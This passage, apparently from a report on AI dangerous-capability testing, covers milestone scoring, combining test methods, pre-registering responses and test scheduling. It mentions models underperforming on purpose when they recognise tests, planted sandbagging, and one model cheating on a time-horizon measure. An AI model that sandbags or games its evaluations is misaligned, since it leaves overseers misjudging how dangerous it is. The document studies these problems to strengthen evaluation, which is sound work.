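Testers also need negative controls, which are cases known to be harmless. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a company that ran its checking tool on 60 clean cases and got no false alarms. By the method for a run of failures, that puts the false-alarm rate below about 5%. The same design would work for AI agents, though the company did not test them.

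Planted cases can mislead if they are easier to catch than real ones. A model told to underperform may leave clearer traces in its reasoning than one that learned to underperform in training, so a monitor that catches every planted case could still miss real ones.

### Partial credit for unfinished tasks

If testers report only that no model completed a task, readers can't tell whether the models failed at the first step or the last. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore favors tests that show gradual improvement over tests that give only a pass or a fail.

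AISI scores models this way on The Last Ones, its simulated attack with 32 steps. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. No model had finished the attack, but the averages showed that newer models were getting further.

The averages were a poor guide to the date. A straight line through them would have reached 32 steps about four years later, but Mythos Preview finished the attack in April 2026. Part of the reason is that AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* used 100 million tokens per attempt, and Opus 4.6 already averaged 16 steps with that budget. Averages also hide the best runs. Some of Mythos Preview's runs finished the attack, but its average was only 22 steps.

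The steps also differ in difficulty. Before April, the best single run had completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. Publishing both figures gives a better idea of how much of the attack a model has yet to complete.

Milestone scoring, the step-by-step method that Phuong and colleagues used on the Gemini 1.0 models, turns partial progress into an estimate of the chance of completing the whole task. Testers multiply the success rates for the separate steps:

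P(whole task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given all earlier steps)

Suppose a task has four steps and the model passes each 30% of the time, so it completes the task 0.81% of the time. In 40 attempts at the whole task, testers have a 72% chance of seeing no success. If they instead make ten attempts at each step, they have an 89% chance of seeing at least one success on every step, and each attempt is shorter. The extra work is in preparing the starting states, which usually requires someone to write a solution.

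For one four-step task, Phuong and colleagues estimated the Gemini models' chance of success at less than one in 2,700. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues checked whether such estimates are accurate. They chose ordinary tasks that models sometimes complete, so they could compare the milestone estimate with the real success rate. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times from each milestone.

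When a full run counted as a success only if the agent completed every milestone in order, the real success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When any run with the right final answer counted, as it would for a real attacker, the real rate fell outside the interval for seven of ten tasks. The method consistently estimated too low because agents had found routes that the milestones didn't include. If a model succeeds 2% of the time by the planned route and 3% of the time by others, milestone scoring can detect only the 2%.

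Højmark and colleagues deliberately picked tasks whose steps depend on one another, which should favour the method. The error is probably larger for a task like hacking a company, where there are many ways in. Because the estimates tend to be too low, a high one is good evidence of danger, but a low one is only weak evidence for ruling it out.

Milestone scoring also requires many more test attempts if an attacker keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an attacker who can make a million attempts, each at a single step of a four-step task. To show that the attacker has at most a 0.01% chance of finishing, testers need about 1,200 failures if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, and about 16 million if it doesn't. The researchers also find that when success is rare and the attacker has many tries, testers should divide their attempts equally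 among the steps that are still hard and make almost none at the steps the attacker will nearly always get through.

Phuong and colleagues had a second method, "expert best-of-N", for tasks where the model fails even at single steps. At each step the model proposes several next actions, and testers rank them by the probability the model assigns to each. An expert goes down the list and picks the first action that would make progress. If that action is at position i, the testers multiply the estimated chance of success by 1/[i(i + 1)], which is 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

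The method never assigns a step a success probability above 1/2, even if nearly anything the model proposed would have worked. A model that needs no help through ten easy steps therefore gets an estimate of one in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that the method underestimated success on every task and that its estimates had little connection with the real rates. It is also slow, because an expert has to read several options at every step. It can still uncover rare abilities that ordinary attempts would miss, so testers could report how often the expert had to intervene without converting that to a probability.

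Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing from physics and engineering, which have better methods for estimating the probability of rare events. One technique starts many runs, copies those that come closest to the event, drops the rest, and corrects the final estimate for the copying. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts this technique to language models by searching the activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. The technique is much harder to apply to an attack that involves dozens of steps and real tools.

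### Different teams with different methods

A different kind of test may not share a fault that affects every repeat of one test. Suppose a company starts with a 10% prior that its model is dangerous and can run six tests. Each test catches 80% of dangerous models unless its method has a fault that makes every test of that kind miss. Each method has an independent 20% chance of such a fault. The chance that all six tests miss a dangerous model is found by applying the common-cause formula to each method and multiplying the results. The last column adds a 5% chance of a fault that defeats every method, as when a model recognises all the tests and underperforms on purpose.

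| Six null results from | Probability of danger | With a 5% chance of a fault common to all methods |
|---|---|---|
| One method, used six times | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Two methods, three times each | 0.47% | 1.0% |
| Three methods, twice each | 0.14% | 0.68% |
| Six methods, once each | 0.02% | 0.58% |

Three tests by each of two methods can bring the probability below 0.5%, the level the company needs if the harm is 1,000, but six tests by one method can't. If all the methods share a fault, even six methods aren't quite enough, and the company would do better to look for that fault than to add a seventh method.

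GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on Zero Energy but solved 17% of the hard challenges that Irregular set on real software and hardware. The results are compatible because Zero Energy requires a great deal of sustained, coherent effort, and Irregular found that Sol did worse on tasks that needed it. Without Irregular's tests, readers would have underestimated what Sol could do to a single product.

Separate teams may still share a fault that comes from the developer. METR says that when it tested Sol, OpenAI gave it a guide to setting up the company's agent software and answers to a questionnaire. Such help should improve elicitation, but a mistake in the guide could weaken OpenAI's tests and METR's in the same way. *Who Audits Whom* notes that nobody has measured how often audits of AI agents fail for a shared reason, so the 20% and 5% in the example are guesses. Testers could measure it by giving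 several teams the same planted faults and counting how often all the teams miss the same one.

### Fixing the response in advance

Bova and colleagues warn that people under deadline pressure may dismiss an alarm as false and then run new tests to justify the dismissal. Retesting this way makes a null result less informative, even though the test itself is the same. Suppose the company with the good test, which catches 80% of dangerous models, repeats it after every alarm and accepts any null result. If the errors in each run are independent, one repeat lowers the sensitivity from 80% to 64%, and two lower it to 51%. The probability of danger after a null result rises from 2.3% to 3.9% with one repeat and to 5.1% with two. At 5.1%, the company should no longer drop its safeguards.

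To prevent this, a company can write down beforehand what it will do in response to each result and how many retests it will allow. Registering a passing mark alone isn't enough. In the sample wording from McCaslin and colleagues, a score above the registered mark leads only to further testing, so a company could follow it exactly and never have to add a safeguard.

Righetti, who helped lead the 2025 laboratory trial, argues in a post for METR that companies need two triggers. One result should start work on safeguards, which can take months, and a later one should require those safeguards to be working reliably.

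Bova and colleagues suggest that testers also record what results they expect if their current estimate of the danger is right, and what they expect if it is too low. For a hacking test with 32 steps, they might expect the model to complete about ten in the first case and 20 in the second. Completing 18 would then be a warning, even though the model would still officially fail the test. The forecasts recorded before the 2025 laboratory trial made its result more useful in the same way.

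Such commitments take almost no effort to write, but they work badly when something unexpected happens. A time-horizon threshold of 100 hours, for example, would have been useless for GPT-5.6 Sol without a rule for counting its cheating. A small trial run can expose such problems before evaluators commit to the rules. AISI's checklist for elicitation research includes running a pilot study, choosing a baseline and choosing a type of analysis.

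### When to run which test

For biology, Righetti proposes running trials with people about twice a year and quick tests on each model released in between. The trials would also show whether the quick tests were still a good guide.

Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million. To cover such costs, Righetti suggests that companies pool their money or that government institutes run the trials. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, a trial could keep recruiting participants as new models came out.

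Even on this schedule, a model that just misses one trial isn't tested until the next one starts six months later, and that trial takes about two months to run. Righetti therefore limits the proposal to releases that the company can at least partly reverse. A company can tighten its filters after a bad result only if it has kept the weights private. Making the fix that late may be acceptable if misuse is unlikely in the meantime.

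In the earlier example, the company's model has a 6.6% chance of being dangerous after a null result from the weak test, so safeguards costing 5 are worth adding. Now suppose the harm of 100 would build up evenly over two years, and a trial would reveal any danger after eight months, when the company could add the safeguards. Waiting for the trial would have an expected cost of about 2.5, compared with 5 for adding the safeguards at once. If the company had published the weights, the trial's result would come too late to help, and the expected cost of waiting would be 6.6.

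Waiting also makes sense only if the trial is likely enough to reveal the danger. If that chance were only 36%, the 2025 trial's chance of detecting a doubling, the expected loss from waiting would be 5.1, slightly more than from adding safeguards immediately.

Bova and colleagues study how to divide a testing budget between tests just beyond what current models can do and much harder ones. If all the tests are near the current level, testers fall behind when progress speeds up. In one simulation, where the danger threshold lay beyond the point at which testing thinned out, the chance of never noticing that a model had crossed it was over 80%. Testing only around a distant threshold leaves testers unable to see models approaching it, so they have no time to prepare. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend doing both kinds of testing and starting early, because testers who start late must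 build more tests in less time and know less about the trend.

AISI has worked roughly like this since 2023, moving from chat-based questions to hacking puzzles and then to simulated networks. The approach depends on testers knowing which tests are harder, and they may not. Sol solved 14% of Irregular's easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the medium challenges and 39% of the hard ones. If the labels don't match what is difficult for models, a model may pass a "hard" test before an "easier" one, and testers may get no early warning.

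### The Cooling Tower result, redesigned

In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections and the test had hardly measured its industrial skills.

Suppose there was a 10% chance that the model could carry out the industrial part, and that a model with that ability would get through the office section in at least one attempt 40% of the time and would then finish the attack 90% of the time. Suppose also that there was a 20% chance that a fault in the simulated equipment made the attack impossible. These figures are invented. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

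| Design | Probability that the model has the ability after a null result |
|---|---|
| Original test | 7.3% |
| Start the model just past the office section, and score each industrial step | 3.0% |
| Have an industrial security engineer complete the attack from the same point, which cuts the chance of a fault to 2% | 1.3% |
| Add a null result from a second team, whose separate method catches 64% of capable models | 0.47% |

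The first change would probably cost the least, because AISI would only have to prepare one new starting state. The second team would cost the most, and a government might pay for it only if the possible harm was so large that the probability had to be below 0.5%.

Before testing, AISI could also publish how it would respond to each possible result. If the model completed the industrial section even once, AISI would warn operators of industrial systems within a week. If the model passed some steps but never finished, AISI would retest it every month with a larger token budget. If it passed none, AISI would treat the null result as valid until it received a new version of the model.

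That last rule would have mattered within weeks, when the newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of AISI's ten attempts.
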